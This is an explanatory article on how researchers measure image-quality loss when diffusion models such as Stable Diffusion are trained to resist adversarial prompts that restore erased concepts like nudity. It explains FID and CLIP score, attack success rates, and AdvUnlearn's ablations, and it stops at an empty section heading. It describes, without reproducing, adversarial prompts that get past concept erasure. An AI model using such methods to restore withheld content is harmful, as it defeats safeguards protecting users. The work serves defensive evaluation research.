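# Measuring quality loss on ordinary prompts in image generators trained to resist adversarial prompts

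## What does it mean for a safety-trained image generator to lose quality on ordinary prompts?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The widely used models learned from huge collections of captioned pictures from the internet. Those collections include sexual and violent images and copyrighted art, so the models can produce such things on request. Researchers have found ways to train a finished model not to produce them, and more recently ways to make that training hold when someone words a prompt to get around it. But a model that no longer produces nudity may also produce worse pictures of ordinary things like bicycles and kitchens, which are what most users want. The size of any measured loss depends partly on how quality is defined and partly on whether the usual scores can detect the change.

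### The parts of a diffusion model

Nearly all of this work concerns diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model from 2022. A diffusion model has a text encoder and a denoising network. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The denoising network starts with random noise and uses the vectors to predict the noise component, then subtracts part of it. It repeats this perhaps 50 times, guided by the vectors each time, to produce an image. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

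Older models denoise images with a UNet, a network that shrinks the image data and then enlarges it again. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, tested an erasure method on both kinds and described erasure on transformers as largely unexplored. Most published numbers therefore come from a four-year-old model.

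Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture for each seed. Comparing one picture from each model is therefore very weak evidence of how the models differ. A fair comparison needs many prompts, preferably with the same seeds for both models.

Safe and unsafe prompts also pass through the same encoder and the same denoising network, so a change to either part can affect both kinds of prompt. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took a text encoder they had trained against nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and put it into v1.5 without further training. The share of attacks that produced nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. Scores on ordinary prompts also got somewhat worse, by about as much as in v1.4.

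### Concept erasure, and the prompts that undo it

Older safeguards filtered prompts or finished images, or retrained the model on cleaned data. Filters leave the model's abilities untouched, so anyone who gets past them can use the full model. Retraining from scratch is very expensive. Concept erasure, which many papers call unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, Van Gogh's style or churches. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into fine-tuning, one-step edits that compute new weights directly, and interventions during generation that leave the weights unchanged.

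Erasure that works on ordinary prompts often fails on adversarial prompts, which attackers alter, sometimes only slightly, to bring back the erased content. Some attackers need access to the model's weights, while others work with prompts alone. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a fine-tuning method from 2023 that later papers use as a baseline, reduces nudity on ordinary prompts, but 73.24% of Zhang and colleagues' adversarial prompts still produced it.

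Results like this led to robustness training. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the two-stage loop that these methods share. The first stage is a search for inputs that still make the model generate the erased concept. The second changes the model so that those inputs no longer work, and the search then repeats on the changed model. AdvUnlearn, by Zhang and colleagues, is an early and much-cited example.

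Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that still produce the withheld content, so a lower rate means a more robust model. Researchers count these images with software, usually NudeNet in the case of nudity. NudeNet reports a confidence score, and researchers choose the score at which an image counts as a successful attack. Farashah and colleagues set this threshold at 0.6 for most of their tests and at 0.45 for one.

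An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. When used to erase nudity, AdvUnlearn had an ASR of 21.13% against Zhang and colleagues' default attack, 39.44% against another and 3.52% against a third. Farashah and colleagues measured an average of 1.38% for it across three ready-made collections of adversarial prompts. Interpreting an ASR also requires the base model's ASR (the rate before any safety training), because that is not always 100%. On those collections, Stable Diffusion v1.4 averaged 92.58% and the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only 42.79%.

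A method can also easily get a low ASR by ruining the model. Zhang and colleagues tested an erasure method called EraseDiff on nudity and found an ASR of 2.11%, far lower than their own method's, but its images looked much alike whatever the prompt was. A model in that state will not produce nudity, but it also will not produce ordinary images on request, such as a picture of a kitchen. ASR therefore needs to be paired with a score from clean prompts, meaning prompts that are neither adversarial nor about the erased concept. Farashah and colleagues describe removing the concept as "in tension" with keeping the model's behavior unchanged on unrelated inputs.

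### Four things that "quality" can mean

Papers use the terms utility, fidelity, generative capability or preservation for what erasure should leave intact, and they group the properties involved differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, puts both image quality and agreement with the prompt under "model fidelity". It helps to treat the properties separately, since a model can lose one and keep the rest.

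The most obvious aspect of quality is realism, which is whether a picture could pass for a real one, without melted hands or smeared textures. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) measures realism as the probability that a generated image falls inside the region that real images occupy, after a neural network has turned both into lists of features.

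Astolfi and colleagues reverse that measure to assess variety, estimating the probability that a real image falls inside the region that the generated images occupy. A model that produces the same flawless golden retriever for every prompt about dogs does well on realism but poorly on variety. They also measure variety for each prompt by generating ten images from the same caption and comparing how similar they are. Variety can fall without safety training. In their comparison, the newer Stable Diffusion models beat the older ones on realism and agreement with the prompt but had less variety. The same tradeoff appears within a single model when the user raises the guidance scale, a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image. Comparisons between a safety-trained model and its base therefore have to hold that setting fixed.

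Match to the prompt is whether the picture contains what the user asked for. One way to test it is to turn the caption into questions (is there a dog? is the dog on a sofa?) and have a second model answer them from the image. A picture can be realistic without matching the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained a model not to produce garbage trucks, and they show its output for the prompt "garbage truck in a parking lot", which is a parking lot with no truck. That is a success for this model, because the truck was what they wanted to remove. If they had trained the model against nudity instead, the same picture would be a failure on an ordinary prompt, even though it is realistic. A score based only on the image would be the same in both cases.

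Preservation is how closely the safety-trained model's pictures match the base model's on the same clean prompts, so its standard is the base model rather than the world or the prompt. For artistic styles, Farashah and colleagues measure it with a perceptual distance between the two models' images. After erasing Van Gogh, for example, they measure how much the pictures for prompts about other artists have changed. Preservation can depend on how close the clean prompts are to the erased concept, so *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports it twice, once within the concept's own domain and once on general prompts.

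Images that differ from the base model's aren't necessarily worse, so poor preservation is more a warning sign than a loss in itself. A method can preserve the base model's images poorly and still nearly match its realism score. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means closer, to compare the images from several erasure methods with both real photographs and the base model's images. The base model scored 13.203 against the photographs. MACE came closest to that score, at 13.313, and would rank first on this measure alone. But its images were 4.561 from the base model's, compared with 3.203 for AC and 3.380 for UCE. MACE kept the general level of realism and variety but changed the images more than those two methods did.

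### COCO captions and the claim that FID "barely changes"

Most papers reduce quality on ordinary prompts to two scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) covers both realism and variety by measuring the distance between the feature statistics of generated images and those of reference images. Lower values are better. The CLIP score covers how well an image matches its prompt, using the similarity assigned to the pair by CLIP, a model trained to relate pictures to text. Higher values are better. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the usual practice for evaluation under attack, using attack success rate (ASR) to measure how well the concept has been removed and FID to measure how much of the model's other knowledge remains.

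The meaning of an FID score depends on the reference images, so two papers can both report FID but measure different things. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it against real data, and Zhang and colleagues use it that way. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) instead compares against images from the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4. FID then measures how well the edited model preserves the base model's output, and the base model itself scores at or near zero.

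The clean prompts nearly always come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft dataset of photographs of everyday scenes with several written captions for each. Astolfi and colleagues call it "ubiquitous" in the evaluation of image generators generally, and erasure research seems to have adopted it from there. Its captions mostly avoid the concepts that erasure methods target, such as nudity and Van Gogh's style. Each caption also comes with a real photograph, so the photographs can serve as the reference set for FID. Once a few papers had used COCO, later ones had a reason to use it too, if only to compare their results with the earlier ones.

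Studies that test on COCO captions differ in how many they use. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 1,000, Farashah and colleagues 5,000, Zhang and colleagues 10,000, and Moon and colleagues 30,000. Mansi and colleagues complain that such differences in data, scores and settings make the methods hard to compare. Tests on COCO captions also reveal little about whether a model can still produce things closely related to a blocked concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that CLIP score on 10,000 COCO captions mainly reflects overall usability, and adds a separate test for related things, such as whether a model trained not to produce guns still produces cameras.

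The field's standard claim, that robustness rises a great deal while FID barely changes, rests on this. Zhang and colleagues report both the strongest example of it and a weaker one. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as their base model and measured FID against real images.

| Model | Concept erased | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD (no robustness training) | Van Gogh's style | 36% | 18.71 | 0.304 |
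| AdvUnlearn | Van Gogh's style | 2% | 16.96 | 0.308 |
| ESD (no robustness training) | nudity | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | nudity | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The claim looks well supported for Van Gogh, where the attack success rate falls from 100% to 2% and FID rises by 0.26, or less than 2%. AdvUnlearn even beats ESD, which had no robustness training, on every metric. Nudity is harder, and "barely" does not describe the quality loss there. FID rises by 2.64, or about 16%, and CLIP score drops by about 7%. Many attacks also still succeed.

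Other researchers are less optimistic about the claim in general. *AEGIS* (2026) calls robust erasure without loss of other content "a central, unsolved problem", and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports that some robust methods substantially degrade images for COCO prompts. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) criticizes the scores themselves. In its object-erasure experiments, the measures of image fidelity and prompt match stayed close to their best possible value for every method except one, and the paper concludes that FID and CLIP score hardly separate the methods. This could mean that almost none of the methods damage the model or that the scores miss the damage, and the scores alone cannot settle which.

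The Van Gogh results also call for caution. UCE, which computes its edit in one step and has no robustness training, ended with an FID of 16.31, which is 0.39 better than the base model. Removing Van Gogh is unlikely to have made buses and sandwiches more realistic, so FID probably can shift by a few tenths when the images change a little. AdvUnlearn's difference of 0.26 is also within that range, so its true loss could equally be zero or somewhat larger than 0.26. Zhang and colleagues report only one FID for each model, so their table doesn't show how much the base model's own score would vary with different random seeds.

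## How are FID and CLIP score computed?

FID is computed for a whole set of images, without using the prompts. CLIP score is computed for each image and its prompt, then averaged. Both use neural networks that other researchers trained for other purposes.

### From images to one number

The first step in computing FID is to resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels and run it through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify labelled photographs from the ImageNet dataset. FID uses the 2,048 numbers, or features, that the last pooling layer produces, just before the network would assign the image a category such as a breed of dog. Most of these features have no obvious meaning on their own, but images with similar content and texture tend to get similar values.

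The next step reduces each set of images to two summaries. The mean, μ, is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance, Σ, is a square table with 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature (how much that feature differs from image to image), and the other entries describe how pairs of features rise and fall together. There are about 2.1 million such pairs. FID ignores everything else about the images. With subscript 1 for the generated images and 2 for the reference images, the formula is:

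FID = ||μ1 − μ2||² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means, which measures a shift in the average image, such as every picture becoming a little blurrier. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, so the second term adds the total variance of both sets and subtracts a quantity that depends on how well their patterns of variation align. If the covariances are identical, the second term is zero.

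The half power is a matrix square root, the matrix that gives Σ1Σ2 when multiplied by itself. FID uses only its trace, which Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, explain is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ1Σ2. The original software computes the full square root before taking the trace, and computing that root took about 10 seconds on their workstation.

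If the features in each set follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, FID is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*). This is the smallest average squared distance that points must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Real features may not be Gaussian, in which case FID compares the Gaussians that have the same means and covariances as the features. These means and covariances are estimated from the images, so the score depends on the number of images.

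### A two-feature example

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two features instead of 2,048. If the features don't vary together, the covariance matrices are diagonal, and the second term becomes the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations (the square roots of the variances).

Suppose the reference images have feature means (0,0) and variances (1,1), and the generated images have means (1,0) and variances (4,1). The means differ by 1 in the first feature, which contributes 1² = 1. The standard deviations are 1 and 2 for the first feature and 1 and 1 for the second, which contributes (2−1)² + (1−1)² = 1. FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The full formula also gives 1 for the second term, because the covariance matrices have traces 2 and 5, the square root of their product has trace 3, and 2 + 5 − 2×3 = 1.

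FID rises when generated images lose variety. If the means stay equal but one generated variance shrinks from 1 to 0.25, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, so FID is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. This is a simplified version of what happens when a model starts drawing nearly the same kitchen for every prompt about kitchens. FID would also be 0.25 if the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5. Because FID is a distance, it doesn't show whether the generated images vary too little or too much.

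FID also rises when features that vary independently in the reference images become correlated in the generated ones. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.6 in the generated images and 0 in the reference images. FID is then about 0.21, even though each feature matches the reference when measured alone. A model that can still draw dogs and grass, but has begun to put grass under every dog, might show this sort of change.

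### What Heusel and colleagues showed in 2017

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to show that their new method of training generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, worked. The usual metric at the time, the Inception Score, rewards images that the Inception network can classify confidently and that cover many categories. They proposed FID because the Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones.

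FID's creators tested it by damaging photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They added noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, turned random pixels black or white, or replaced some of the faces with ImageNet pictures. They applied each kind of damage at three levels of severity. FID rose with severity every time, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved.

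This is good evidence that FID detects severe damage. Heusel and colleagues also describe it as consistent with human judgment, based on these tests and on sample images at FIDs from 500 down to 3. But most of the disturbances were large even at their mildest. The lowest level of contamination, for example, replaced a quarter of the faces. The experiment therefore can't show whether FID reliably detects the slight changes that matter in robustness training, where the differences in dispute are a few tenths of a point. It also used only faces, and FID seems to behave differently on more varied pictures.

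### The reference images

The two-feature example shows how much FID depends on whether the reference images are real photographs or the base model's own. If all the variances are equal, the photographs have mean (0,0) and the base model's images have mean (1,0), the base model's FID against the photographs is 1. Suppose erasure moves the model's mean by 0.1. FID rises to 1.21 if the move is directly away from the photographs, but only to 1.01 if it is sideways, to (1,0.1). If the move is toward the photographs, FID falls to 0.81 and the erased model appears to have improved. This may be what happened when UCE scored better than its base model after Van Gogh was erased. Measured against the base model's images, FID is 0.01 in all three cases.

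The kind of photographs in the reference dataset also affects FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings from 15 to 50 denoising steps and scored them against six datasets, using prompts suited to each. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID also improved on the two datasets of faces, but it got worse on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K.

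Their explanation is that FID measures different things on different datasets. When the reference pictures resemble one another, as faces do, FID mostly tracks the realism of individual images. When the pictures are as mixed as COCO's, it tracks variety more closely. On COCO, variety accounted for 83% of the changes in FID across their settings and realism for 68% (the two overlap), whereas on one set of faces the figures were 67% and 99%. Six datasets are too few to establish the cause, especially as the prompts changed along with the photographs. But the reversal on COCO is a problem for erasure research, which nearly always uses that dataset. A safety-trained model could produce slightly better-looking but less varied pictures and get a worse FID, or produce slightly worse-looking but more varied pictures and get a better one.

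### Resizing and compression

Stable Diffusion v1.4 normally produces images 512 pixels wide, which the software must shrink before passing them to Inception. To shrink an image properly, a program must first average neighboring pixels, using a wider area the more it shrinks the image. Without that averaging, fine detail such as hair turns into jagged false patterns, called aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that PIL, a common Python image library, shrank images correctly, but the widely used PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID did not.

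They measured the effect by computing FID between two copies of the same real face photographs, shrunk from 1,024 to 299 pixels by different methods. The FID should have been close to 0. It was 0.64 between two of PIL's own methods, 4.36 between PIL and PyTorch, and 7.43 for a crude method that skips pixels. For comparison, StyleGAN2, a strong face generator at the time, had an FID of 2.98 when PIL shrank both the real and the generated images, and 7.45 when PyTorch shrank the generated ones instead.

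That kind of mismatch can easily happen when researchers download precomputed reference statistics and process their own images with different software. Using the same method for both sets removes most but not all of the problem. StyleGAN2's FID was 2.75 with PyTorch used for both sets, and on a dataset of faces from artworks, switching from PIL to PyTorch changed the FID from 65.32 to 57.46.

The file format of the images also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues saved real face photographs at 256 pixels as JPEG files, at PIL's default quality of 75, and compared them with the uncompressed originals. People could hardly tell the two sets apart, but the FID between them was about 21. The effect is weaker for larger images, so it is probably smaller for Stable Diffusion. Compression can also improve the score. When the researchers slightly compressed the output of a StyleGAN2 model trained on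 JPEG pictures of churches, its FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48, because the real pictures contained compression marks that the model had not fully learned to imitate. That improvement is twice the 0.26 that AdvUnlearn lost in erasing Van Gogh, although the two were measured on different data.

Parmar and colleagues also found that the choice of resizing method could change which model, or which stage of one model's training, scored best. They released a library, clean-fid, that standardizes these steps. Other software details can also cause small differences. The documentation of torch-fidelity, another evaluation library, describes several ways to align an image's corners during resizing, each of which gives a different result.

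### Guidance, samplers and steps

Changing the guidance scale also changes the images, and therefore FID, even if the model's weights stay the same. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the guidance scale sets how far to push the prediction toward the prompt. *REG* (2025), a paper on guidance methods, reports an FID of 9.62 for an ImageNet generator without guidance and 2.21 with it.

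For Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 5,000 COCO captions, it reported an FID of 20.27 with constant guidance and 23.19 with guidance that varied over the denoising steps along a cosine curve. The model's weights were identical in both cases, yet the difference of 2.92 is larger than the 2.64 by which AdvUnlearn raised FID when erasing nudity. For the larger and newer SDXL, the same switch raised FID from 23.73 to 32.14. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) instead lowered FID on COCO from 31.2 to 28.37, with no change in CLIP score, by training a small network to choose the guidance for a different, frozen text-to-image model.

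More guidance can make individual images look better but worsen FID. *DiffMoE* (2025) attributes this to ImageNet's reference photographs, which vary in quality, so a set of uniformly polished images doesn't resemble them. Something similar may explain why SDXL scores worse than v1.4 on COCO.

The sampler is the rule that turns each noise prediction into the next, cleaner image. Simple samplers such as Euler's method take one straight step at a time, while Heun's method evaluates the network a second time to correct the step. With Heun's method, the model tested in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) reached an FID of about 2.79 at 25 network evaluations, and further evaluations barely changed the score. With fewer evaluations, part of the score came from the sampler's errors rather than from the network. The effect of the number of steps can vary, as the COCO results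 of Lee and Pak show. Hugging Face's guide for practitioners, *Evaluating Diffusion Models*, recommends repeating the test with different seeds and numbers of steps and reporting the average.

Even when the base and safety-trained models share all these settings, the result applies only to those settings, because safety training might reduce image quality more at one guidance scale than at another.

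### Why FIDs from different papers cannot be compared

Published FID scores on COCO for nearly the same model show how large the combined effect of these choices can be. Zhang and colleagues report 16.70 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, *REG* reports 20.27 for the same version, and *How Much To Guide* (2025) reports about 53 for v1.5. The two versions are too similar for v1.5 to be three times worse. The number of images probably accounts for some of the spread, because smaller samples raise FID. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, found that changing the size of the reference set could shift FID by as much as the gap between a good generator and a poor one.

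Absolute thresholds fail for the same reason. According to the *FID* page in the manual for eval-learn, a toolkit that tests unlearned models, unmodified Stable Diffusion typically scores between 10 and 30, and scores above 50 indicate significant degradation. By that rule, the v1.5 model in *How Much To Guide* would count as significantly degraded, although nobody had erased anything from it.

A safety-trained model's FID can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the base model's FID from the same test. If a paper copies the base model's score from an earlier publication and computes only its own method's score, the difference between them reflects both the training and any differences in test settings. Subtracting each paper's base score helps when comparing papers, but a 1-point rise in one setup doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of damage as a 1-point rise in another.

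### CLIP score

If someone shuffled all the generated images so that each belonged to the wrong prompt, FID would stay exactly the same. CLIP score would drop sharply. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers. The score is based on the cosine similarity of the two lists:

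cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (||I|| × ||T||)

Here I is the list for the image and T is the list for the prompt. The dot product I · T multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the division removes the effect of their lengths. For the lists (3,4) and (4,3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Real images and captions score much lower. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who introduced the metric in *CLIPScore*, generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4.

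The CLIP score was designed to judge software-written captions for existing photographs, and image-generation researchers later used it to judge images. One of the original tests compared the scores of a correct caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

Papers report CLIP score on different scales. Some give the plain cosine, such as 0.31. The software behind Lightning AI's *CLIP Score* multiplies it by 100 and sets negative values to zero, so the same result becomes 31. Hessel and colleagues multiply by 2.5 to stretch the usual range to 0–1, which would turn 0.31 into 0.775. AdvUnlearn's drop from 0.311 to 0.290 after erasing nudity is 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, or about a twentieth of the range that Hessel and colleagues observed.

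CLIP score also helps interpret a change in FID. When *REG* switched Stable Diffusion v1.4 to the cosine schedule, FID got worse by 2.92 but CLIP score rose slightly, from 30.68 to 30.80. A worse FID with a steady CLIP score might therefore reflect only a shift in the balance between variety and polish. In AdvUnlearn's nudity result, both scores got worse, which makes real damage more likely.

Two papers' CLIP scores may not be comparable even after converting the units, because CLIP comes in several versions that produce different cosines. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, while Lightning AI's software uses the larger ViT-L/14 by default. *How Much To Guide* reports a CLIP score of about 25 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with about 31 for v1.4 in both *REG* and the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The gap is nearly three times the drop that AdvUnlearn caused, and is most likely due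 to a different version of CLIP.

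## Why would training against adversarial prompts damage ordinary images?

When Zhang and colleagues used AdvUnlearn, an adversarial training method, to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, FID worsened from 16.70 to 19.34. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed, which can help identify the cause of the damage. But each version has only one score, so small differences may be noise.

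### How ESD erases a concept

AdvUnlearn starts from the training objective of ESD, which reverses the guidance that normally steers an image toward its prompt. For each noisy image, ESD computes a target from the base model's predictions:

target = ε₀(∅) − η × [ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)]

Here ε₀(c) is the base model's noise prediction for a concept prompt c, such as "nudity", and ε₀(∅) is its prediction for an empty prompt. The difference in brackets is how the word "nudity" changes the prediction. The target shifts the empty-prompt prediction in the opposite direction, and η scales the shift (Zhang and colleagues used 1). If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "nudity", its target with η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

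Training then changes the weights, θ, to bring the new model's prediction close to that target:

L_ESD(θ, c) = average of ||ε_θ(c) − target||²

The average runs over noisy images and denoising steps. This formula constrains the model's output only for the concept's prompt, so the model's pictures of bicycles could get much worse without changing the loss.

### Adding adversarial prompts

AdvUnlearn replaces the plain wording of the concept with adversarial inputs. Its loop of searching and updating can be written as one problem inside another:

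minimize L(θ, c\*) over θ, where c\* is the c′ that minimizes L_attack(θ, c′)

The inner problem is to find c\*, an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model). L_attack is small when the erased model's prediction for c′ resembles the base model's prediction for the concept. The outer problem is to update the weights. In the simplest version, L is the ESD loss. The search runs again for each of the 1,000 updates.

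The adversarial search probably makes training change the weights more. With ESD alone, the loss and the updates shrink as the model learns its one target. With the search, each update trains against the input that currently restores the concept best, so the loss can stay high and the weights can keep moving. This explanation is plausible but untested, because AdvUnlearn's ablations (tests that remove or swap one part of a method) measure the resulting images, not how much the weights move.

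Adding the search to ESD raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48 and made the sample images for clean prompts look much less realistic.

### The retain penalty

To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues added a second term to the outer problem:

L(θ, c\*) = L_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ × average of ||ε_θ(r) − ε₀(r)||²

Here r is a clean prompt from a retain set. The new term is zero when the erased model predicts the same noise as the base model for these prompts, and it grows as their predictions diverge. The weight γ sets how much this term counts relative to erasure. Any benefit to realism comes from keeping the erased model close to a base model that was already realistic.

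The retain set had 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object class. A large language model removed candidates likely to lead to the erased concept. Each update used five prompts picked at random, so each prompt came up about 20 times during training. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

The idea came from image classification, where adding unlabelled data to adversarial training had improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy. The results for nudity, with FID measured on COCO-10k, were less favorable:

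| Method | Part trained | Adversarial search | Retain penalty | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | no | no | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | no | no | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with search | UNet | yes | no | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | yes | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | no | no | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | yes | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

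In the UNet, the search raised FID by 8.30 points and lowered ASR by about 30 percentage points. Adding the penalty then lowered FID by 6.60 points but raised ASR by about 21 percentage points. The resulting model was slightly more robust than ESD but produced slightly worse images.

The final version of AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder, beats the UNet version on both ASR and FID. Zhang and colleagues tried the encoder partly because it is smaller than the UNet and can be reused in other models. But plain ESD, which uses no adversarial prompts, badly damaged image quality when applied to the encoder, with an FID of 59.10. Its ASR of 3.52% is the lowest in the table, but this is probably another model that seems robust because its image generation is broken.

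The table has no row for a text encoder trained with the penalty but without the search, so it doesn't show how much of AdvUnlearn's final loss of 2.64 points comes from the adversarial prompts. Some of the loss may come simply from erasing nudity in the text encoder. The only comparison that isolates the search uses the UNet without a penalty, and few people would want to use that model.

A stronger search doesn't always do more damage to ordinary images. When Zhang and colleagues cut the search from 30 steps to one, each training update ran about six times faster, but ASR rose from 21.13% to 28.87% and FID worsened slightly, to 19.92. If the damage depended only on the strength of the search, FID should have improved.

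### How much to protect, and which prompts

Changing γ shows the tradeoff more directly. As Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score on clean prompts improved from 0.282 to 0.300, compared with 0.311 for the base model, but ASR rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. The strongest penalty they tried thus recovered about three-fifths of the CLIP score lost at 0.1 and nearly tripled ASR. Their choice of 0.3 is a compromise, and someone who cared more about image quality could reasonably choose a higher value.

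The choice of retain prompts also matters, and it raises a doubt about the test. AdvUnlearn's retain prompts name object classes from COCO, and the quality test uses COCO captions. The training might therefore protect the very objects that appear in the test, while pictures of other things get worse unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues also tried an equally large retain set built from ImageNet classes, which gives a partial check:

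| Source of retain prompts | Screened by language model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | no | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

With screening, the ImageNet prompts gave a slightly better FID and CLIP score than the COCO prompts, even though the test used COCO captions. The overlap between COCO prompts and test captions therefore doesn't explain AdvUnlearn's low FID of 19.34. But the ImageNet version also erased nudity much less thoroughly, which usually makes it easier to keep quality high.

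The experiments with γ allow a rough comparison at nearly equal quality. With COCO prompts and a γ of 0.7, the CLIP score was 0.300 and ASR was 36.63%. With ImageNet prompts, the CLIP score was 0.299 and ASR was 45.07%. The overlap could account for up to the full difference of about eight percentage points in ASR, although COCO's classes may be a better choice for other reasons. ImageNet also contains many everyday objects that turn up in COCO captions. Results from either retain set are a poor guide to prompts that resemble neither, such as a medieval battle or a diagram of a cell. Zhang and colleagues show reasonable pictures for a few subjects outside the retain set, including a cassette player, but a few chosen pictures are weak evidence.

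Removing the COCO prompts that might lead to nudity cut the attack success rate from 38.03% to 21.13%, while FID rose by about half a point. The screening instructions listed prompts about attractive clothing and specific body parts as examples of what to remove. Protecting such prompts apparently helps the model keep its ability to generate nudity, but if they are left out, the penalty doesn't protect ordinary pictures closely related to nudity.

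### Shared weights

The usual explanation for the damage is that a model stores many concepts in the same weights. Bui, Vuong and colleagues argue in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) that no part of the weights is responsible for just one concept, so removing one concept changes others.

A toy model shows how this damage could happen. Suppose each prompt is a list of three numbers, and the model multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results to get its output. All three weights start at 1. Let "woman" be (1,0,0), "bathtub" (0,1,0), "bicycle" (0,0,1) and "nudity" (1,1,0). The output for "nudity" is 2, and the smallest change to the weights that brings it to 0 makes them (0,0,1). This change also lowers the outputs for "woman" and "bathtub" from 1 to 0, but leaves the output for "bicycle" at 1.

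Suppose a search finds that the input (0,1,1) still gives an output of 1. The smallest change that brings this to 0 gives the weights (0,−0.5,0.5), and the output for "bicycle" falls to 0.5. Training against the adversarial input has spread the damage to a prompt unrelated to nudity. A penalty can prevent the damage to "bicycle". With the weights (1,−1,1), the outputs for "nudity" and the adversarial input are both 0, while "woman" and "bicycle" keep their original output of 1. But the output for "bathtub" goes from 1 to −1. No choice of weights can keep all three ordinary prompts at 1 while holding "nudity" at 0, because "nudity" in this model is exactly "woman" plus "bathtub". A real network is not linear and has far more weights, so it has more room to separate concepts.

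Erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion without adversarial training mainly damages images of related concepts. Bui and colleagues erased a concept this way, then generated 200 images for each of several other concepts with both the base and the erased model, starting from the same noise. After they erased nudity, the CLIP score fell most for words such as "naked", "women", "men" and "person", and hardly at all for "bamboo" or "garbage truck". After they erased garbage trucks, it fell for "boat", "car" and "bus" but hardly for "women". Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with and without adversarial prompts in training, which would show whether they spread the damage further.

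*AEGIS* also offers evidence from gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights raises a loss fastest. *AEGIS* compares the gradients of the erasure loss and a retention loss, and reports that they often conflict during training, so that reducing one loss raises the other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the retention loss measures only how far the weights have moved from the base model's weights. Any training that keeps moving them in the same direction will conflict with it, even if the images from clean prompts get no worse.

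### A wider region of prompts

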